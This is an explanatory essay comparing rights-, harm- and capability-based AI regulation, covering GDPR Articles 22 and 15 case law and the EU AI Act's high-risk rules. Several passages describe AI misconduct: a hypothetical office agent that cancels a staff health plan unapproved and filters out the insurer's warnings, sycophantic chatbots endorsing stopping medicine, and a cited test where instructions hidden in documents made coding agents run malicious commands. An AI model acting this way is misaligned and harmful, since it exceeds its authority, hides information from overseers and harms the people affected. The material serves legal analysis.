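# Rights, Harms or Capabilities: Three Framings of AI Regulation Compared

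## Three ways of writing AI rules, and three kinds of failure

AI regulation is the body of laws, government orders and agency rules that governs how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI). Most of it is new. *Governing AI* (Gutiérrez, 2026), a UNESCO guide for legislators, notes that since 2016 many countries have passed laws that mention AI by name. These laws differ in reach and strictness and, more basically, in their trigger, the fact that makes a law apply. The trigger might be that a bank's software turns down a loan applicant, a fraudster clones a voice, or a company trains an unusually powerful model. Each of these events can trigger a law, usually a different one that puts duties on different people.

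### What switches a rule on

A rights-based rule gives a person a claim against whoever uses an AI system, such as a claim to notice, an explanation or human review. The rule applies when the system's use affects that person. Under Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019, for example, an organisation that makes a significant decision about someone by automated processing alone must tell that person in writing, and the person may then ask for a new decision. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, contains a similar right.

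A harm-based rule forbids specific harms or uses, or holds someone responsible for them. Colombia amended its criminal code in 2025 to raise the penalty for impersonation when the offender uses AI, for instance to make a deepfake (a fabricated image, recording or video of a real person). The offence does not depend on the model's size.

A capability-based rule applies to a model because of what it can do, or because of a proxy for that, such as training compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Such a rule can apply before anyone has used the model.

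Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The total is roughly the number of chips times the operations each chip performs per second times the length of training in seconds. A developer that runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, with each chip sustaining 5 × 10^14 operations per second, uses about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the 10^25 threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) poses large-scale risk, but below the 10^26 in Biden's order. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 in 2025, according to a law-firm summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

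*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes this sort of threshold as a "simple decision rule" under which anyone who exceeds a set value on some measure gets more scrutiny. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute suits this purpose because it rises with a model's ability and outsiders can check it early in the model's life. It concedes that better algorithms keep lowering the compute a developer needs for a given level of ability, and it recommends the measure only as a first filter. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a compute threshold does not govern what people do with a model after training.

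### Why "risk-based" is not a fourth framing

Much writing on AI law uses another label, "risk-based". Gutiérrez lists it as a separate category beside rights and liability, but notes that laws often combine categories. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) found American and European lawmakers converging on it. A risk-based rule imposes duties that grow with the estimated risk of a use or a model. This tells a company how heavy its duties will be, but not what triggers them or whether anyone harmed has a claim. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) looked at European food safety and Australian financial supervision and concluded that scholars and officials have no agreed definition of the term, using it for any system that sorts things by risk before deciding how to regulate them.

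The EU's AI Act, the best-known example of risk-based regulation, contains rules of all three kinds. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Email spam filters and computer games are at the lowest level and face few duties or none, according to *Risk levels*, published by Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Practices at the highest level are banned. Recital 26, in the European Commission's published text, presents the bans, the requirements for high-risk systems and the transparency duties as parts of a single risk-based approach. But the Act's rules have different triggers. The bans are harm-based, the extra duties for models above 10^25 FLOP are capability-based, and the right to an explanation of certain decisions is rights-based.

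Rights also enter the Act in a less obvious way. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that "risk" there includes harm to fundamental rights, which legislators weigh against the purposes a system serves. The Act prohibits emotion recognition in the workplace because legislators judged that the harm outweighed the purposes. This is different from giving employees a right they can invoke themselves. Some civil society groups object to the weighing itself. Gutiérrez reports their position that human rights are "non-negotiable" and apply whatever the level of risk. This objection has force, but a right that depends on someone bringing a claim puts the burden on the person with the least information.

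Kaminski goes further, arguing that risk regulation usually starts from the assumption that people will adopt the technology and regulators should fix it, so the option of not using it tends to drop out. She also argues that this approach works best for harms that can be counted, can present a political choice as a technical one, and seldom compensates the injured. A particular law can offset these weaknesses of the method by including a ban or a right to sue.

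### Before the harm or after it

Some rules apply before anyone gets hurt. In 1958 the US Congress added the Delaney Clause to federal food law, which in effect barred any additive that research showed might cause cancer. Other rules apply after an injury. Under tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury, a court decides who pays for an accident.

The standard economic account of when liability works better than rules set in advance comes from Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). It identifies four factors: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the danger, whether the party at fault could pay for the whole harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. For AI, these factors point in different directions. A developer knows far more about its own model than a government agency does, which favours leaving precautions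 to the developer and making it pay for mistakes. Two other factors favour rules in advance, because a large enough disaster would exceed what any company could pay, and a person wronged by software may never learn that software was involved.

Kaminski adds reasons specific to AI for setting rules in advance. The systems are opaque, so cause and effect are hard to establish after harm occurs. Programmers often cannot foresee the harm, which weakens the threat of a lawsuit, and the expertise needed makes cases more expensive to argue. Rules set in advance avoid these problems but have another, because it is much easier to predict that AI systems will fail than how they will fail. In a formal model of the same year, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell found that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. Neither reduces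 risk by the right amount by itself, because the regulator knows too little and the injurer may escape suit or run out of money.

This division cuts across the three framings. A harm-based rule can be a ban, which acts beforehand, or a liability rule, which acts afterwards. A right to notice can come before a decision takes effect, while a right to human review comes after it. Capability-based rules nearly always act early, since their trigger is a property of the model. So naming a rule's framing does not settle how it will work, and a comparison needs to ask more. Five questions do most of the work:

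1. What switches the rule on? If the trigger misses an event, nothing else in the rule matters.
2. Does the rule act before harm or after it?
3. Who has to notice the problem? It may be the injured person, the company or a regulator, and some problems are visible to only one of them.
4. Who must act? EU law separates the provider, which develops a system or model and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. A duty on one can leave the other free.
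5. What is the remedy? A corrected decision, a payment, a fine and the withdrawal of a product help different people.

### Novel, agentic and catastrophic failures

A novel failure is a kind of harm that no rule named when the rules were written. For example, a chatbot can warmly agree when a user suggests stopping a prescribed medicine. Engineers call this tendency to agree and flatter "sycophancy". The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) links it to severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths. Legislators who listed dangerous uses of AI a few years earlier were thinking mainly of uses such as hiring software and facial recognition. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) attributes the gap to a common assumption in AI rules that people can identify and list the harms in advance.

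An agentic failure is a harm that comes from a series of actions the AI system chose itself, with little or no human review of each. An ordinary chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an AI agent plans and takes actions towards a goal. Software connects the model to tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment system. The model picks a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. This can go on for hours. An agent asked to find a cheaper flight might, as steps towards that goal, move the trip by a day and cancel a non-refundable hotel room without anyone approving the cancellation.

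Attackers can also make agents misbehave. In one set of tests cited by the United Nations panel, attackers hid instructions in documents that AI coding agents read, and the agents ran the malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. The panel also found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their own instructions, and reported growing evidence of cases where they do not. Because human review does not automatically improve outcomes, the panel advises assigning people to uncertain decisions and those that call for ethical judgement, rather than to every step.

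A catastrophic failure is a very large harm that is hard to reverse, such as mass deaths or the loss of control of an AI system. Dams are a familiar comparison. Governments inspect them before they fail because a right to sue the operator afterward does little for a town downstream. The size of the danger is much less certain for AI than for dams. The panel concluded, for instance, that AI is lowering the expertise people need to develop engineered biological agents, but that the extent of the risk of a deliberate pandemic remains poorly understood.

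The three kinds of failure overlap. An agent could cause a catastrophe, and the way it did so could be new to every rulebook.

### An office agent cuts costs

To compare the three framings, suppose a country has one rule of each kind, and a firm there with 300 employees gives an AI agent access to its email, contracts and supplier accounts. The office manager tells the agent to cut running costs by a tenth before the end of the quarter. The agent sends a cancellation notice for the largest contract on file, the staff health plan. It also sets up a mail filter that archives the insurer's replies, including a warning that cover will lapse in 30 days. The manager sees that costs have fallen. Nine weeks later, a hospital tells an employee who is halfway through a course of treatment that she has no insurance.

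Its rights-based rule entitles people to written notice of any significant automated decision about them, and to human review on request. It is doubtful that the rule applies here, because the agent cancelled a single contract and made no separate decision about any employee. If a court accepts that losing cover is enough for the rule to apply, the employer owed everyone a notice, but it did not know there was anything to report, so the employee finds out from the hospital. A review can restore the plan but does not pay for the weeks without one.

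The effect of a harm-based rule depends on how it is drafted. A list of forbidden uses that covers, say, covert manipulation and the social scoring of citizens would not apply to the cancelled insurance. A rule that makes firms liable for losses their software causes would let the employee recover the cost of her treatment, once she had shown how the instruction led to the cancellation. The emails in the archive folder would help her show this. The prospect of such a claim might also have persuaded a careful firm to require a manager's signature on every cancellation.

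The capability-based rule applies only if the agent runs on a large enough model, and it puts its duties on the company that trained that model. That company had to test the model before release, and a good test might have caught a tendency to hide messages from the user. The rule gives the employer no duties and the employee no claim.

The balance would shift if 50,000 firms had installed the same agent and given it the same instruction in the same week. Individual claims would come far too late to help patients in treatment, and testing the agent at the developer before any firm bought it would be much more useful.

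### Young laws and a thin record

Little is known about how well any of these rules work in practice. Most of the laws are young, several have not taken effect, and regulators have enforced few of them. The United Nations panel inventoried corporate, national and international governance instruments and judged that evidence of their real-world effectiveness "remains thin". A comparison therefore has to rely on the text of the rules and on what each would have required in real incidents. This favours well-drafted rules over well-enforced ones, because the text of a right doesn't show how many people use it.

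Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to guide, calls this the "evidence dilemma". The dilemma affects some rules more than others. A court that awards compensation judges an event that has already happened, whereas a legislature that sets a compute threshold has to choose the number in advance.

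Incidents are also an imperfect guide. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a growing number of incidents with AI agents in a field that generally lacks transparency and standard safety practices. Companies and testing institutes disclose some failures in detail, but there are probably others that outsiders haven't heard about.

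## The GDPR's right to contest an automated decision

Data protection law has a longer record than most AI law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, and its Article 22 deals with decisions that software makes about a person with no human involved. The article does not mention AI. It applies based on how a decision affects someone, so it covers a points table in a spreadsheet as well as a large neural network. The EU's highest court has ruled on what counts as a decision and what explanation the person can demand.

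### What Articles 22 and 15 provide

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's health, reliability or performance at work.

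An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards.

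These rights are of little use to people who cannot find out why the software refused them. Under Article 15, anyone may ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them. If it has made an Article 22 decision about them, they may also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. The word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, which is not binding by itself, and lawyers long disputed whether the GDPR gave people a right to one. The EU's AI Act, Colorado's AI legislation and Chinese data protection law contain related rights.

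### Who decides when one company scores and another refuses

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies credit scores. It estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan by grouping them with people who have similar characteristics and assuming they will behave similarly. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

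Under that argument, only the lender makes a decision, so Article 22 would apply to the lender, which does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA does know, but would not have to explain the calculation because it had made no decision. An administrative court in Wiesbaden therefore asked whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. It relied on a finding by the referring German court in Wiesbaden that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. Producing such a score is lawful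 only under one of the article's three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court doubted that Germany's statute on scoring was enough to meet the exception for decisions authorised by law, because the statute regulates the use of scores and not their production.

Companies can no longer escape the rule simply by splitting the work between them. The Court gave no figure for how much influence a score needs before it counts as a decision, so a bank whose staff overrule the score in a fifth of cases could argue that it does not draw strongly on the score.

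### One refused applicant, step by step

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman known as CK, whom a mobile phone operator had refused a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her anything more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the GDPR. The company had explained that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not let CK understand how it had arrived at her score.

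That judgment was final and enforceable, but the Vienna city authority responsible for enforcing it rejected CK's application. It considered that the company had done enough, although the company had supplied nothing new since the ruling. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what information she needed. This included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, and the value the company gave her on each factor. To let her check the company's answer, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

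The Vienna court also noticed that the information CK had received showed very good credit, while the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court reasoned that the right of access would be useless if a company could hand over inaccurate information. In February 2022 it referred its questions to the Court of Justice, which answered three years later.

The Court held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Giving them a complex formula or a description of every step does not satisfy this right, because most people could not use either. A company must give an explanation even if its system is complex. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. It also held that, if the company had withheld the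 profile behind the refusal, CK could obtain that profile and an explanation of why it differed from the one she had been shown.

A simple scoring rule shows why this kind of explanation is useful. Suppose an agency starts everyone at 50 points, adds 2 for each year at the current address up to a maximum of 10, and subtracts 15 for each unpaid bill. A phone operator refuses a contract to anyone who scores below 40. An applicant with three years at her address and two unpaid bills scores 50 + 6 − 30 = 26. Staying longer at the address could raise her score to 30 at most, but with one fewer unpaid bill she would have scored 41 and got the contract. If she is told this, she knows to check the unpaid bills, and if one of them belongs to someone else she can have the record corrected. A modern model may combine hundreds of factors, which makes such explanations harder to produce and less complete.

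The Court ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests in that case. It also held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian statute that generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret.

CK won this ruling five years and four months after an Austrian court first found in her favour. It entitled her to an explanation, which she could use to correct her data, contest the decision or claim compensation. A human reviewer who looked at the same file would still be free to refuse her the phone contract.

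### How many people get this far

Nobody has a full count of how often people contest automated decisions. Requests go to the company concerned, and the GDPR does not require companies to report them, so regulators and courts see only those that become disputes. The two judgments are therefore a skewed sample, because cases in which a company promptly corrects its mistake do not reach court.

Still, people seem to have made little use of the right in its early years. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) pointed out that *OQ v Land Hessen* was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. The case came five and a half years after the GDPR took effect. Regulators also treated the two women differently. Hesse's data protection commissioner took more than 19 months to reject OQ's complaint, on the ground that nobody had established that SCHUFA had breached the German scoring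 statute. The Austrian authority backed CK, but another public body then declined to enforce the result.

People may contest automated decisions more effectively when they act together. Uber drivers have used GDPR access requests to defend their rights as workers, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page of the German news site netzpolitik.org. Drivers who compare their files can see patterns that they could not see in one driver's file. Article 80 of the GDPR also lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them, which spreads the cost and gives the case to people with more experience.

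### The proposed changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a rewrite of Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU laws. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, argues that the rewrite would widen the contract exception and make automated decisions easier to justify. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, deleted the rewrite from its first compromise text early in 2026.

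The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The position keeps the current definition of personal data, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported, and that definition determines whom the GDPR protects. The European Parliament was due to settle its position in February 2027, but in December *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that negotiations there had paused after a split within the EPP, the largest party group. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text, the 2016 version of Article 22 remains in force.

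The changes to Article 15 may matter more. The compromise text that EDRi analysed would let organisations refuse access requests if they can demonstrate an "abusive intention". But someone who suspects a problem often has to start with a broad request because she does not yet know what to look for. EDRi wants the law to state that a request is not abusive merely because it is broad or exploratory. Without that statement, companies would have another reason to delay access, the stage where CK lost years.

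### An identifiable person, a decision and someone who notices

Article 22 works well for novel failures where software makes a clear decision about someone, because nobody has to list the harm in advance. If a bank replaced its points table with a language model that began refusing people because of the tone of their emails, each refusal would trigger the same duties, even though no legislator in 2016 had that in mind. Article 22 does not help a user whose chatbot warmly agrees when she wants to stop a prescribed medicine, because the chatbot makes no decision about her that she could contest.

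Harm spread over many people is also hard for any one applicant to detect. Suppose a scoring model rates everyone who has recently moved home slightly too low, and banks wrongly refuse 4,000 people in a year as a result. If one in 200 demands an explanation, 20 people learn that a longer stay at their address would have changed the answer. That explanation is true and sounds reasonable. The error appears only when someone compares thousands of scores with what borrowers later repaid, which one applicant cannot do. Where the comparison involves other people's personal data, the Court of Justice requires the company to give that data to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

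A regulator could find the error without a complaint, since Article 22 is a prohibition, but it would need a reason to examine that model and staff who can test it. Article 22 does not apply if the effect on each person is too small to be significant. If an algorithm overcharged two million customers by 30 cents each, it would take €600,000 in total, and probably none of them could invoke Article 22.

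AI agents can make it hard to identify the decision a person would contest. Suppose a firm tells a recruiting agent to fill a post within a week. The agent searches online profiles, writes to 40 people in an order it has chosen and offers interviews to the first twelve who reply. A candidate near the end of the list replies within the hour, but the interviews are already taken. The agent never rejected her, but she could argue that the order of the list was the decision, relying on *OQ v Land Hessen*, in which the Court treated an earlier step that largely determined the final refusal as a decision. Her case would be weaker if the result came from a dozen steps, none of which mattered much alone. It would also be weaker if a manager had really examined the shortlist, because the software would no longer have decided alone.

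If Article 22 does apply, the firm has to explain what the agent did. That requires a record of each step, since an explanation the agent writes afterwards may not match what produced the result. The article is also stricter for people who have no dealings with the firm, because the firm can rarely rely on a contract or consent to let an agent make a significant decision about them. Without either, the decision is unlawful unless a statute permits it. The protection helps only once somebody knows about the decision, and the office agent's cancellation of the health plan went unnoticed for nine weeks.

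Article 22 offers almost no protection against a catastrophe. People who die because someone used a model to help build a weapon are not the subject of an automated decision, and a human review afterwards would not help them. Article 35 does require organisations to assess data processing in advance if it is likely to put people's rights at high risk. But that duty concerns the use of personal data, not a model's ability to help build a weapon.

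### Are the rights a cover for managing risk?

Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, dispute the widespread view that Europe regulates technology primarily to protect fundamental rights, a view they associate above all with the legal scholar Anu Bradford. They accept that the GDPR and the AI Act are full of rights language, but they see these rights as tools for managing risk and balancing interests. They argue that the legislation stems from Europe's historical need to prevent conflict between states, integrate their economies and keep society stable. They compare the EU with the United States on data privacy, cybersecurity, health care, labour and misinformation, and conclude that the European system "is not meaningfully rights-based".

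Kaminski had already described EU AI law as a form of risk regulation. Mei and Sag go further by challenging the moral authority that EU law gains from the language of rights. If EU law expresses fundamental rights, a country that chooses another approach appears to neglect them. Without that presumption, they argue, supporters of the EU model need evidence that it is better. They do not claim that the American approach is superior.

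Parts of Article 22 fit their account. A government can authorise automated decisions by statute, and the GDPR's preamble states that data protection is not an absolute right. The Commission was also willing to loosen the article in the name of simplification. The AI Act fits it even better, because most of its duties fall on companies whether or not anyone makes a claim.

The best reply comes from the two judgments. Austria's legislature had weighed trade secrets against access and generally preferred the secrets, but the Court of Justice held that it could not settle the matter in advance. CK could enforce her claim against a company that resisted it and a statute that stood in the way, so her right is hard to describe as rhetorical cover. The need for balancing does not prove much either, since European courts balance most rights against other interests. Mei and Sag mainly explain why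 the EU wrote its rules, and a rule that legislators adopt for stability can still give someone a claim. Their demand for evidence is harder to answer. A country thinking of copying Article 22 should consider the years CK spent obtaining an explanation as well as the article's text.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence takes a similar idea beyond the EU. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the treaty for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. Parties must ensure that people whose human rights an AI system significantly affects can get enough information to contest decisions that the system made or substantially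 informed. This is wider than Article 22 because it covers decisions in which a human took part. But the convention binds states, which have some choice over how to apply it to private companies, so a refused applicant still depends on her own country's law for a claim against the company.

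## The EU AI Act's high-risk uses, and AI agents that have no fixed use

The GDPR lets a refused applicant demand an explanation, but she has to suspect a problem first. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts duties on the companies that make and use AI software, and most of these duties apply whether or not anyone complains. Legislators borrowed the method from product safety law. A lift manufacturer checks its product against legal requirements, documents the result and answers to a market regulator if the lift is dangerous. The AI Act applies this method to software that ranks job applicants or assesses benefit claims, and its manufacturer must check for harm to fundamental rights, among other dangers.

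The Act's heaviest duties depend on what a system is for. That works well enough for ranking software, which does one job. An AI agent that can answer email, book travel and read CVs has no fixed use, so it is much harder to tell whether those duties apply.

### Two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The product route covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, if that law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. Software that determines when a lift can safely open its doors would normally qualify, but software that only shortens the wait for a lift would not, unless its failure could endanger someone.

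The other route is a list of uses in Annex III, grouped into eight areas:

- biometrics, such as facial recognition
- critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water or electricity
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential services, including credit, health insurance and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
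- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Only particular uses within each area count as high-risk. In employment, the list includes software that filters applications, evaluates candidates or monitors workers' performance, but not software that prints payslips. Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exception. Providers decide for themselves whether a system is exempt, but Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported that Parliament and the Council had agreed to make them register even the systems they consider exempt.

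The list reaches further than Article 22 of the GDPR in one way, because it applies even when a human makes the final decision. Another law firm, Arthur Cox, explains that the European Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a legal requirement for high-risk systems, so oversight cannot also be a reason to take a system off the list. The woman who challenged SCHUFA needed the Court of Justice to rule that a credit score was a decision, whereas under Annex III, software that assesses a person's creditworthiness is high-risk whoever decides on the loan.

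So the trigger is a named use, as in a harm-based rule, even though much of what the Act protects is people's rights.

### What the provider and the deployer must do

A company that sells software for ranking job candidates must, as the provider, run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use, to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must also know where its training data came from and examine the data for bias. To check whether the software marks down candidates of one ethnic group, the company may need data on ethnicity, which EU law normally protects strictly. The Act allows the use of this data as an exception, but the company must delete it after correcting the bias.

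The software must also record events automatically and come with usable instructions. Its design must let a person understand its output, override it and stop it. The provider usually assesses its own compliance, since the Act requires an outside assessment only in limited circumstances. The provider then registers the system in an EU database and puts it on sale.

An employer that uses the software is the deployer and has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and monitor the system. If it sees a serious risk, it must suspend use. It must keep the logs and tell candidates that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them.

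Many of these requirements are general. For example, a high-risk system needs an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and technical standards are supposed to show companies what that means. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management. Even finished standards may leave a lot open. The accuracy standard sets out metrics and methods but no minimum score, so the seller of the ranking software would still decide what level of accuracy is enough.

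### The rights assessment and the right to an explanation

Two articles are closer to a rights-based rule. Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, and the specific harms those groups could face. They must also describe how people will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints. They then notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for product safety, of the results.

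The duty in Article 27 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover ordinary private employers, even though hiring software is on the high-risk list, so Article 27 protects job applicants less than loan applicants.

Article 86 gives people the right to a clear explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If asked, the deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt. The right also covers decisions in which a human took part, which fills a gap in the GDPR. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a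 right, and it does not entitle anyone to a new decision.

### When the rules apply

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. Its main effect was to delay most of the high-risk rules, which were due to start six days later. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, attributed the need for the change to late standards and compliance tools and to governments that were slow to appoint regulators.

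| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone systems (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Rights impact assessment (Article 27) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | unchanged |

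The two rights provisions have different dates because they are in different chapters of the Act. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, the third of which contains Article 27. The Omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so on paper people have had the right to an explanation since August 2026.

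It is doubtful that people can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. The right applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the Annex III systems does not apply until December 2027. The Omnibus also amended Article 111, under which the whole regulation applies to operators of older high-risk systems only if the design changes significantly after the start date. A refused applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. The argument that she must wait looks stronger, but no provision settles the matter. In the meantime, she can still use her rights under the GDPR.

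The exemption for older systems may last well beyond 2027. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a provider that has placed just one unit of a given type and model on the market before the deadline can keep selling that model as long as its design stays the same. A company that launches ranking software in November 2027 could therefore sell the same version to private employers in 2030 without meeting any of the high-risk requirements. Companies that update their software often will probably lose the exemption sooner, depending on what regulators consider a significant change.

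### Two objections to treating rights as risks

Leufer and Hidvégi, who have both worked for the digital rights organisation Access Now, object to the Act's whole design in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*. They contrast it with the GDPR, which they regard as rights-based, and argue that moving away from that approach undermines the Act's ability to protect human rights. The GDPR protects everyone whose personal data an organisation handles, even if the risk is small, whereas most of the AI Act's protections apply only to systems on its list. Software that ranks would-be tenants for a private landlord by how quietly they are likely to live is not on the list, although being turned down for a flat can matter more to someone than being turned down for a loan. Someone harmed by a listed system cannot sue under the Act either, but can complain to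 the market surveillance authority, which decides what to do.

The usual defence is that the Act adds to the GDPR. The tenant keeps her data protection rights, and the Omnibus restated that the AI Act does not affect them. The product-safety duties also catch errors that no individual could find. For example, the provider of the credit model that rated recent movers slightly too low has to examine its data for bias, and it can compare thousands of results. This defence works in the EU but is weaker elsewhere. Leufer and Hidvégi expect the risk-based approach to spread to countries that take EU law as a model. A country that copied the AI Act without having something like the GDPR would impose the duties on companies but give individuals few of the claims they have in the EU.

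In *The Developing Law of AI* (2023), Kaminski criticizes risk regulation for assuming that a technology will be used. She calls this "techno-correctionist," a term from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. The text of the Act supports her criticism. Article 9 limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or better information, so it excludes harms that neither could fix. Article 27 requires a city to say what it will do if its fraud-detection software harms benefit claimants, but not to consider whether caseworkers would do the job better without the software.

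Kaminski herself offers some of the replies. She accepts that AI harms are often spread across society and that the people affected struggle to organise, which makes individual lawsuits a poor remedy. She also argues that good risk regulation should include outright precaution and liability. The Act does ban some practices, and providers may not sell a high-risk system if they cannot reduce its remaining risk to an acceptable level. Alessandro Mantelero, whom she cites, argues that risk regulation can and should protect human rights.

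These replies work best for uses that legislators have already considered. A new use is permitted by default until somebody adds it to the list. The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas. A chatbot that encourages a user to stop taking her medicine falls outside all eight, so adding it to Annex III would take new legislation. Annex III also does little about catastrophic failures outside critical infrastructure, because a model's ability to help build a weapon is not a use its provider intends. The Act addresses that danger mainly through its separate rules for general-purpose models.

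### Classifying an agent by its intended purpose

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small vending machine at its office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and was supposed to make a profit. It found suppliers and spotted demand for speciality drinks, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. It once offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When someone pointed out that it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team. A later version, with better models and a second agent acting as CEO, did much better at Anthropic. But at the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

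Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) open *Regulating AI Agents*, the most detailed study of how the AI Act applies to agents, with the experiment. They find that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Running a vending machine, for example, is not an Annex III use. An agent that sorted benefit claims would be high-risk, even if it ran on the same model and failed in the same uneven way.

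Whether a system is high-risk depends on its "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) try to stop companies that sell general agents from avoiding the high-risk duties by never mentioning uses such as recruitment or credit. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude the high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended and the system as high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service will not help if the advertising promotes it.

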